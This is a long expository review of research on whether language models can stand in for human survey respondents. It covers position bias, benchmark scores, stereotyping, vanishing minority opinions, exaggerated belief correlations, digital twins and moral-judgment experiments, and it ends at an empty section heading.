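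*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. When the prompt named no country, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking for the view of a particular country, such as China or Russia, made the answers more similar to those of people there, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into a country's language didn't reliably make the answers similar to those of its people.

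### Answers that depend on the letter A

Some of these results may reflect the layout of the questions more than anyone's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave more than 40 models a questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the team shuffled the answers many times and averaged the results, models of all sizes moved towards an even split across the options.

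Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on option A, regardless of the option's content. The model appears to be 70% in favour when "yes" is listed first and 30% in favour when "no" is. Averaging the two orders gives 50/50, the same as choosing at random.

That average can still be mistaken for an opinion. If one group splits 52/48 on the question and another splits 80/20, the model's 50/50 average is 0.02 from the first group in total variation distance and 0.30 from the second. A researcher could conclude that the model represents the first group well, when the two are close only because that group is almost evenly divided. Across surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

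This undermines the claim that base models share the outlook of any particular group, but it is a weaker objection to the findings about post-trained models. A pull towards an even split can't produce 99% approval of a president. A strong bias towards the first option could produce that result on one question, but it wouldn't produce a liberal lean over hundreds of questions unless the liberal answer usually came first.

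Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas with demographic and political characteristics and say how warmly it felt towards social and political groups. The average scores were close to those in a large American election survey. But small changes to the prompt changed the spread of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Changing only the order of a person's details in a prompt has also moved simulated results by more than ten percentage points.

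Researchers can average over many orders and wordings to remove the error specific to any one of them. Without that step, a simulated five-point difference between two groups cannot be interpreted. Larger errors that recur across models and prompts are harder to dismiss.

### How close models come to the public

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, guard against the even-split problem by building it into the score. A model gets 0 if it does no better than guessing that all answers are equally popular, and 100 if it matches people exactly:

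score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal guess's distance from people)

Both distances are total variation distances. The test averages the denominator over each dataset, because a question on which people were evenly split would otherwise cause a division by zero.

The formula is easiest to follow on single questions. Here the same model output meets two different publics:

| Question | People | Model | Model's distance | Equal guess's distance | Score |
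|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 95 / 3 / 2 | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 92 |
| Divided | 50 / 30 / 20 | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −140 |

The model has the most popular answer right both times. On the divided question it would still have done better by knowing nothing.

SimBench combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and choices between gambles. The participants come from more than 130 countries, and 27.9% of the data is from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Of the test cases, 7,167 are about each dataset's participants as a whole, and the other 6,343 are about groups such as people aged 30 to 49, on questions where groups differ significantly. All the questions are in English, even those from surveys in other languages, so the test doesn't measure whether a model does better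 in a population's own language.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. These are some of their scores:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Post-trained | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Post-trained | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Post-trained | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Post-trained | 28.40 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Base | 15.90 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Post-trained | −21.36 |

The best model scored about 40, meaning it closed about 40% of the distance between guessing that every answer was equally common and the actual distribution of people's answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than the equal guess. The best models of early 2025 therefore predicted people's answers much better than a bias towards the letter A would allow, but a researcher who picked a small, cheap model could have done better by using the equal guess instead.

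The comparison between base and post-trained models is less reliable than the ranking makes it look, because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used the probability of each option's letter, a method that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues criticised. They asked post-trained models to state percentages, because this gave those models better results. Some of the apparent advantage of post-training may therefore come from asking for percentages.

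Larger models did better, though with diminishing returns. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5 scored 23.76 with 32 billion parameters and 27.61 with 72 billion. Extra time to reason didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, at 39.46, when it reasoned before answering. Scores correlated at 0.939 with those on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam that requires a lot of knowledge. That makes sense if estimating public opinion mostly requires knowing about it, and it suggests that the much stronger models released since would score higher.

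Another finding is that post-training improved results on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, which gives less reason to expect steady progress. Hu and colleagues explain that post-trained models follow the task's instructions better, which improves results on all questions, but also give less spread-out answers, which worsens results when the public's answers are spread out. The two rows of the worked example show how a narrow spread of answers can help on one question and be a serious fault on another.

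G. Elliott Morris tested several models on American political opinion for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, he reports an average error of 4 percentage points for the best model and 23 for the worst. The average error for demographic groups was about 8 points, and errors were larger still on questions that went beyond what the models could have learned in training. Further results from the same work, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), show that even the best model overstated disapproval of Donald Trump, and that the error on that question reached 15 points for Black respondents.

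An error of 4 points on presidential approval is impressive, but approval is the easiest case, because pollsters publish the figures every week and a model's training data may include hundreds of them. The models did worse on questions whose answers nobody had published, which are the main reason people commission surveys.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans’ Distributional Responses*, compared two methods on the Cooperative Election Study, a large and well-regarded poll of political issues: having a model play individual respondents repeatedly, and asking it once for the percentage of people who would give each answer. Asking for percentages was consistently more accurate and much cheaper. Its errors also varied more predictably across groups and questions, so a researcher could better anticipate where it would fail. This is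 useful because anyone using a model in place of a survey has no human answers to check it against.

### The Pew study of digital twins

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Smith and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic surveys based on digital twins with high-quality polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

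Comparing digital twins with the people they copy avoids one weakness of surveys as a standard. A poll can miss the kind of Republican who never answers polls, so a model could in principle be right about Republicans in general and still disagree with the poll. With twins, people who never answered are in neither group, so they can't explain any difference between the two.

A Pew Research Center Q&A on polling had already summarized earlier studies, some of them Pew's own, which found that AI estimates tended to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. The gap between the parties fits what Ceron and colleagues found in the training data, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and by a wider margin in the data used for post-training. This doesn't prove that the data caused the errors. A simple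 lean to the left also can't explain the errors for both groups that Pew singles out, Republicans and Black adults, because Black adults mostly vote Democratic. Stereotyping could explain both, because a stereotype is inaccurate wherever a group is more varied than its reputation.

In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

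### How minority answers disappear

Near-universal answers turn up in other studies too. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Compared with the human respondents, the models severely under-represented minority opinions. (The title refers to Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of "what they say".)

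Li, Li and Qiu suggest that this happens because the models favour whichever answer is most likely to be correct for each person. That would remove minority opinions from the results. If 60% of a group oppose a policy, 40% support it, and nothing in the profiles separates the two camps, a model that always says "oppose" is right about 60% of the individuals. A model that says "oppose" 60% of the time and "support" 40% of the time, at random, is right about only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. But the second model reproduces the group's split, whereas the first makes the group look unanimous. Cross-entropy, the penalty used in pre-training, would favour the second model, while a score that only counts right and wrong answers would favour the first.

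Li, Li and Qiu also found that accuracy at one level of detail didn't carry over to another. A model's estimate for women as a whole might be right because its estimates are ten points too high for younger women and ten points too low for older ones.

A simulation of the 2020 presidential vote has the same flaw. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a collection of notes on this research, Sun and colleagues produced a synthetic sample whose overall result was almost identical to that of the human survey. But 99.96% of the simulated Democrats and 99.22% of the simulated Republicans voted for their own party's candidate, while in that year's exit polls about 6% of each party's supporters did not. The simulation therefore left out nearly everyone who crossed party lines, the voters a campaign most wants to hear from. The overall result was still close because the missing defectors from each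 party roughly cancelled out.

The models in Morris's study also almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of the human respondents did, as FlowingData notes. Bisbee and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT's answers varied less than people's, although its averages were accurate.

None of this makes people look better than they are, since a public that unanimously opposes immigration is no more virtuous than a divided one. Opinion surveys are a poor way to test whether models idealise people, because their questions are mostly about politics, where there is seldom an answer that everyone would admire.

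### Do models exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

Pew's finding that models exaggerate the differences between groups seems to contradict a study of climate opinion. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 people from a nationally representative survey and compared the models' answers to 20 questions with the people's real answers. The models made the groups too similar by overstating concern among the less concerned groups and understating it among the more concerned ones.

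The topic of a question doesn't explain much about whether models exaggerate or blur the differences between groups. The models blurred the groups on climate change, one of the most divisive questions in American politics, but Sun and colleagues' simulated partisans were too loyal when choosing a president, which is also a divisive question. These results don't fit the expectation that models would exaggerate on politically divisive questions, where they have read a great deal about each side, and blur the groups on everything else.

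A second possibility is the amount of detail in the profiles. If a prompt gives only a person's age and sex, the model has to infer the party, and simulated Democrats and Republicans will resemble each other more than real ones do. Adding the party should increase the difference. This has some support, since Bisbee and colleagues got worse results when they left out party and ideology. But a more elaborate method doesn't guarantee accurate results for groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll possible, and the poll's results for groups were still systematically wrong.

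That leaves the measure. The same set of answers can show differences that are too large by one measure and too small by another. Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about climate change, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), and that a model gives every member of a group the same moderate answer:

| | Concerned group | Unconcerned group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: share choosing 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 10 / 30 / 55 | 50 / 25 / 20 / 5 | |
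| Model: share choosing 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | |
| Average score, people | 3.35 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Average score, model | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Share worried (3 or 4), people | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Share worried (3 or 4), model | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The same answers can be scored in two ways, with opposite results. The model shrinks the difference between the groups by about a third if we compare average scores, because the concerned group is less concerned than it should be and the unconcerned group is more concerned, as in the climate study. If we compare the share of each group who are worried, the model exaggerates the difference from 60 points to 100, and each group is unanimous, as in Pew's study.

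The numbers are invented, and they show only that Pew and Kim and colleagues could both be right about similar answers. Checking whether both are right would require applying both measures to both sets of data.

A related effect arises on questions with only two answers. When a model leans too heavily towards each group's majority, the effect on the difference between groups depends on whether they have the same majority. If 70% of one group and 40% of another say yes, giving everyone their group's majority answer turns a 30-point difference into a 100-point one. If the figures are 90% and 60%, it removes the difference. The same model could therefore exaggerate group differences on abortion and miss them on a less divisive subject. This effect doesn't fit the climate result well, because there the most concerned groups moved down, not up.

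The full percentages in each group are more useful to readers of these studies than an average or a single share, because either of those can hide a fault that the other would reveal.

Kim and colleagues found one error that would remain whichever measure was used. The models seemed to produce the same difference between men and women in every racial group, which matched the survey pattern among White and Hispanic Americans but possibly not among Black Americans. A model would make this kind of error if it estimated Black women's opinions by adding together the general tendencies of women and of Black Americans. Checking its results for women and Black Americans separately wouldn't reveal the error.

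The "possibly" is necessary because the groups are small. If about 12% of the 978 respondents were Black, as in the country as a whole, about 60 would be Black women, and a percentage based on 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. SimBench avoids combined groups like this for the same reason, even though it draws on much larger surveys. But Hu and colleagues found that models had the most difficulty with groups defined by religion or ideology.

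### Compared with people's own guesses

Comparing a model with a survey makes sense when the model is meant to replace a survey, but models often replace someone's guess instead. For example, a manager who wonders how older customers will react to a change would, without a model, ask a colleague rather than commission a poll. The relevant comparison is then between the model's accuracy and the colleague's.

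*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had people estimate how members of a given group would answer questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about books, which put their guesses on the same scale as model output. The paper also varied how models expressed their answers, and found that the models described a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them. A person who guesses "about 60% of them would say yes" is also describing the group, so the fair comparison is with a model's stated percentages. Comparing human guesses with the answers of many simulated personas would put the model at a disadvantage.

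People often misjudge what other groups are like and what they believe, so matching human accuracy is a low standard for a language model. *The Parties in Our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2018) found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People are only a little better at estimating opinions. *The Perception Gap* (More in Common, 2019) found that Democrats and Republicans each thought about 55% of the other side held extreme views, when about 30% did.

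Morris's average error of 8 points for demographic groups is much smaller than the errors of 25 or 35 points in the human studies. This makes it plausible that models guess better than people do, at least on subjects that pollsters have covered well. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the questions were different and the human studies picked subjects on which people were likely to be wrong.

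Human errors also resemble some of the models' errors. People overstate how extreme and how uniform the other party is, much as the synthetic respondents' answers in Pew's study exaggerated the differences between groups. A model could have learned this from what outsiders write about a group, the problem that Wang and colleagues raised. If so, a manager who checks the model's answer with a colleague may find that they agree because both answers reflect the same stereotype.

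## Individual people and how their beliefs fit together

A simulated public can match the real one on every question and still give most of its members the wrong mix of views. Researchers mostly compare models with surveys one question at a time, which ignores which answers the same person gives together. Suppose that a survey asks 100 people whether they support abortion rights and whether they support higher taxes on the rich, and that half say yes to each:

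| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30 | 48 |
| Yes to abortion rights only | 20 | 2 |
| Yes to higher taxes only | 20 | 2 |
| No to both | 30 | 48 |
| Total yes on abortion rights | 50 | 50 |
| Total yes on higher taxes | 50 | 50 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The total variation distance between the real and simulated answers is 0 on each question alone, but 0.36 over the four combinations of answers. The simulation reduces the number of people with mixed views from 40 to 4. A party using the simulation to look for voters who agree with it on only one of the issues would find hardly any.

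A model could get all four combinations right and still get individuals wrong. If someone shuffled the names on 100 perfect transcripts, every number in the table would stay the same, but only about half the transcripts would match the named person's real answer on abortion.

### Beliefs that predict each other too well

Political scientists use the word *constraint* for how strongly a person's beliefs predict one another. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it in 28 language models. They gave the models personas with demographic traits and compared the models' answers to 52 attitude questions with those of respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American academic survey.

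One of their two measures comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person. In political data this sum often resembles a left–right scale. Constraint is the share of all the variation in answers that this one score, the first principal component, accounts for. If every pair of n questions has the same positive correlation r, the share is

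(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For the two questions in the table, the first measure is 60% for the real people and 96% for the simulated ones. For 52 questions, it would be about 2% if the answers were unrelated, 12% if every correlation were 0.1 and 41% if every correlation were 0.4. The second measure uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when some answers completely determine another, so it also reflects links unrelated to the leading score.

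The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than real people. They overemphasised the leading dimension and lacked the weaker patterns found in human answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the leading dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in the model's answers to GSS questions when the model knew only people's demographics, compared with 14% in the same people's real answers. The team has since updated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

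Much of the excess constraint seems to come from the persona. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona's traits constant, constraint fell far more in the models than in people. People of the same age, race and education still differ in other ways that link their beliefs, but a model has little to go on besides the description.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strongly a persona's description controls a model's answers. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and asked them 15 attitude questions. Among the real participants, the profile accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. In the models' answers, the profile produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. People's answers varied along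 nearly ten effective dimensions and the models' along about five, as one would expect if the same few details shaped many of the answers. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential detail, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Running the same persona repeatedly also supplied little of the missing variation, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in people.

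Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only weakly connected to one another and that the politically engaged are the main exception, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which builds personas from underlying attitudes. If he was right, a model that links everyone's beliefs tightly makes the whole public look like its most politically engaged members.

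*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between pairs of attitudes, even on dissimilar subjects, and could predict some of a person's attitudes from others. Both this earlier result and the findings above can be true, because a model can reproduce the pattern of correlations while exaggerating their strength. If three real correlations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the model's are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the pattern is exactly right but every correlation is three times too large.

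Simulations that exaggerate correlations can mislead researchers about causes. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents overstated the correlation between believing misinformation and intending to share it. The simulation gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks, which mattered most in the human data. A platform that relied on the simulation might try to correct users' beliefs when it would do better to look at how users are connected. The paper therefore recommends treating it as a failure when simulated responses have a cleaner structure than human ones.

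### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is built from more information about a person than a demographic profile contains. For the first large test, Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the GSS, a personality questionnaire and other tests. The team then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer as that person.

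The original 2024 version reported a "relative accuracy" of 85% on the GSS. This is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers again two weeks later. The result attracted a lot of interest, and a company based on the work has raised $100 million. The updated version, with Claude Opus 5.5, makes it easier to judge what such a figure means:

| Source of the prediction | GSS answers predicted correctly |
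|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer has a relative accuracy of 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, even though it ignores every difference between people. It is therefore more informative to measure improvement over that baseline. Demographics alone close only 5% of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, while the interview and survey together close 67%. Little of this improvement comes from looking up answers. The team removed GSS questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, and the transcripts directly state the answer to only about one in ten of the remaining questions. For about four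 in ten, they contain information the model can reason from. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The richer information also reduced the leading score's share of the variation from 43% to 24%, which is still well above the human 14%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They used people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and other traits. The team invited them back for 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and put the same questions to their twins. Altogether, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. The main results come from GPT-4.1:

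| What the model was told | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Giving the twins hundreds of the person's other answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with giving them 14 demographic facts. It did raise the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who score high also score high.

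Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving, using the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The ratings from twins based on demographics might both be 3, one point off for each person. The ratings from twins based on fuller descriptions might be 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. In the real data on this question, the fuller description raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

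These twins are best at ranking people, though a typical correlation of 0.2 is weak. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall. The correlations are low partly because the earlier answers contain limited information about the new questions. A conventional machine-learning model with the same information stayed below a correlation of 0.29, even after training on 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The twins had seen no such answers, yet their correlations matched those of a conventional model trained on about 180 people. This makes them useful to a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will be more receptive to a policy before running a study.

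Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* On average, a twin's answer was 13% of the scale away from that of a persona based on demographics alone, but 25% away from the real person's.
- *Representation bias.* The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
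- *Ideological bias.* The twins were more likely than their originals to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- *Hyper-rationality.* The twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions that their originals got wrong, and to choose answers that reflect stronger reasoning.

The twins trusted others and were hyper-rational, which suggests that they give an idealised picture of people. The correlation was also lower on questions where one answer is more socially desirable, and Peng and colleagues found signs that the twins tended to choose that answer.

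Better information about a person can partly correct the first two distortions. Park and colleagues found that twins based only on demographics agreed with a generic simulated respondent 75% of the time and with the people they simulated 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the people they simulated 73% of the time. This test was easier than Peng's in one respect, because the GSS questions were closer to what people had already discussed or answered than Peng's new experiments were.

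The two teams' headline correlations also measured different things. In the original study, Park and colleagues calculated a correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated one across people for each question. If nearly everyone rates honesty highly and tax fraud low, twins that all give the average rating for each question will do well on the first measure. They will score zero on the second because their answers don't differ from person to person.

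### How consistent people are with themselves

Defenders of digital twins reply that it is unfair to expect a copy to be perfect when people don't always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues' participants changed about one GSS answer in five within two weeks. A twin that gets 27% of the answers wrong is therefore only about seven points worse than the person's own earlier answers. This is a good reason not to blame the model alone for a raw error rate.

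However, a twin can exceed the benchmark set by people's own consistency. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question on seven days out of ten. Her answers on two separate days would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, but a program that always predicts yes would be right 70% of the time. A twin that only matches people's own consistency may therefore still have missed a good deal about them.

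People's inconsistency also can't explain the simulations' errors on questions that people answer consistently. In economic games played for real money, Park and colleagues' participants made very similar choices two weeks apart, with a correlation of 0.90. The simulations' choices had correlations of 0.45 to 0.57 with the participants' choices, and simulations based on interviews or surveys did no better than those based on demographics.

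### When predicting individuals better makes the totals worse

As in the earlier example of a group split 60/40, always giving the likeliest answer predicts individuals best but erases the minority. Telling the model more about each person doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose that half the public are Democrats, of whom 90% say yes to some question, and half are Republicans, of whom 60% do. Overall, 75% say yes. A model that knows each person's party could use that information in different ways:

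| How the model answers | Individuals predicted correctly | Share of yes answers | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores party, says yes 75% of the time | 62.5% | 75% | 0 |
| Says yes at the rate of the person's party | 67% | 75% | 0 |
| Gives the likeliest answer for the person's party | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |

Using a person's party improves individual predictions without making the total less accurate, as long as the model varies its answers in the right proportions. Always choosing the most likely answer improves individual predictions further, but it removes the quarter of the public who say no and makes one answer look universal, like some of those Smith found in Pew's synthetic surveys. This conflict between accurate individual predictions and an accurate total shrinks as the model learns more about each person, because if it knew everyone's answer for certain, its predictions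 would add up to the true total.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave models progressively fuller profiles of people and measured how well they predicted both individual answers and the overall distribution of answers. In 26% of the steps, one kind of accuracy improved while the other got worse. For example, when a large Qwen3 model received a quarter of the available profile details instead of an eighth, it predicted individuals' attitudes to immigration more accurately, but the total variation distance between its predicted distribution and the real one rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The share of people it predicted would answer "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, although only 31% had given that answer, and its share for "very good" fell from 7% to 3%, when the real figure was 11%.

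Huang and Lee (November 2026) found in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* that changing the prompt can have the same effect even when the information in it stays the same. They had three models predict how 340 GSS respondents answered two questions about vaccines, and varied the layout of each respondent's profile and where it listed their party. Agreement with individuals rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, though only seven of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fit of the whole distribution clearly improved in 15 comparisons and clearly worsened in only two.

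Both exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety. In the better-supported exception, agreement rose because the model's predictions became more spread out, while their average squared error increased slightly. Choosing the likeliest answer doesn't explain this exception. Huang and Lee used each model's most common reply over ten runs, but the result was the same when they used a single random reply.

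Under the basic prompt, a minority answer did nearly disappear on their other question, which asked whether vaccines are safe. Of the respondents, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% of people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. Huang and Lee suggest that some of these respondents had no opinion, and that the models inferred one from their profiles anyway.

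## Experiments on moral judgement and motives

Questions about right and wrong often have an answer that nearly everyone admires, so they are a better test than political opinion of whether models idealise people. In an early study, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers to GPT-3.5. The scenarios described acts such as yelling at a waiter, stealing a parking space and saving someone from being hit by a car. Given 16 examples, the model rated each act from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In one dataset, the team could also compare the model's ratings with those of each gender and age group, and those correlations were all above 0.93.

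The result encouraged people to think of models as possible study participants. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), Kurt Gray, one of the psychologists on the team, wondered whether researchers would still need to ask people questions if GPT gave the same answers. Dillion and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they call the correlation "just one anecdote" and suggest that moral ratings may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on obvious features such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflicted. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

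### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose that for every act

model's rating = a + b × people's average rating

If a model's ratings equal a plus b times people's ratings, the correlation between the two is exactly 1 for any a and any positive b. For example, if people rate theft at −3, pushing into a queue at −1 and rescuing a child at 3, and the model's ratings are 1 plus half of people's, the model gives −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The correlation is perfect even though the model rates pushing into a queue positively and people rate it negatively.

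Matthew Grizzard's team had 940 people and two OpenAI models rate 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's averages, but in 52 of the 60 situations a model's rating clearly differed from the human one. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also used little of the rating scale.

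Correlating averages also ignores disagreement among people. An act that everyone rates at 0 has the same average as one that half of people rate at −4 and the other half at 4. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models reproduced the range of human responses better when the prompt asked for standard deviations and the proportion of people giving each response. Such a prompt elicits the described distribution, which is often more accurate than the enacted one.

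A correlation between verdicts also does not show whether the reasons behind them match. Two observers can both rate a whistleblower's character 4 out of 6 even if one thinks she wanted to protect patients and the other thinks she wanted to ruin a rival but did the right thing anyway.

### Rewording the scenarios

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that models rate a scenario by its resemblance to text in their training data rather than by its meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, they changed the meaning of 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded set, and tested four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

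On the original wording, the models' correlations with people were between 0.97 and 0.99. These are less impressive than they seem, because people's average ratings fall into two widely separated groups, with 16 acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and the other 14 between −3.5 and −2.0. A program that gave 1 to every good act and −1 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 on these 30 acts. The models' ratings were also more extreme than people's, the same pattern that Grizzard's team found. GPT-4o-mini's average was 3.7 for the good acts, compared with 3.0 for people, and −3.9 for the bad ones, compared with −2.7.

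The rewording produced much larger differences:

| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
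| Setting traps to kill stray cats → to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Shielding a partner from falling debris → shielding money | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |

People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points. The average change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. On the reworded acts, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. CENTAUR did no better than the Llama model it is built on, despite its training on psychology experiments.

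Part of this drop comes from the new scenarios. Their acts no longer divide neatly into good and bad, so people's average ratings are closer together, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. Some scenarios are also very strange, such as blocking one's wife from leaving Earth or closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed widely about them. Participants may also have missed some of the changes, since they rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection as fairly good, with an average of 1.76. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* reports that models match people better on scenarios that participants find clear, so the confusing ones probably put the models at a disadvantage.

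But odd items don't explain why GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win at −3.90. On eight of the 30 reworded acts, its average rating was on the opposite side of neutral from people's. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to check a model against people for every new use. None of the four models is close to the best available now, and a stronger one would probably recognise that nobody in the marathon scenario is cheating. The result still weakens the original inference from the 0.95 correlation, because a model could match people's ratings that closely on published scenarios while taking little account of their content.

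### Inaction and the answer "no"

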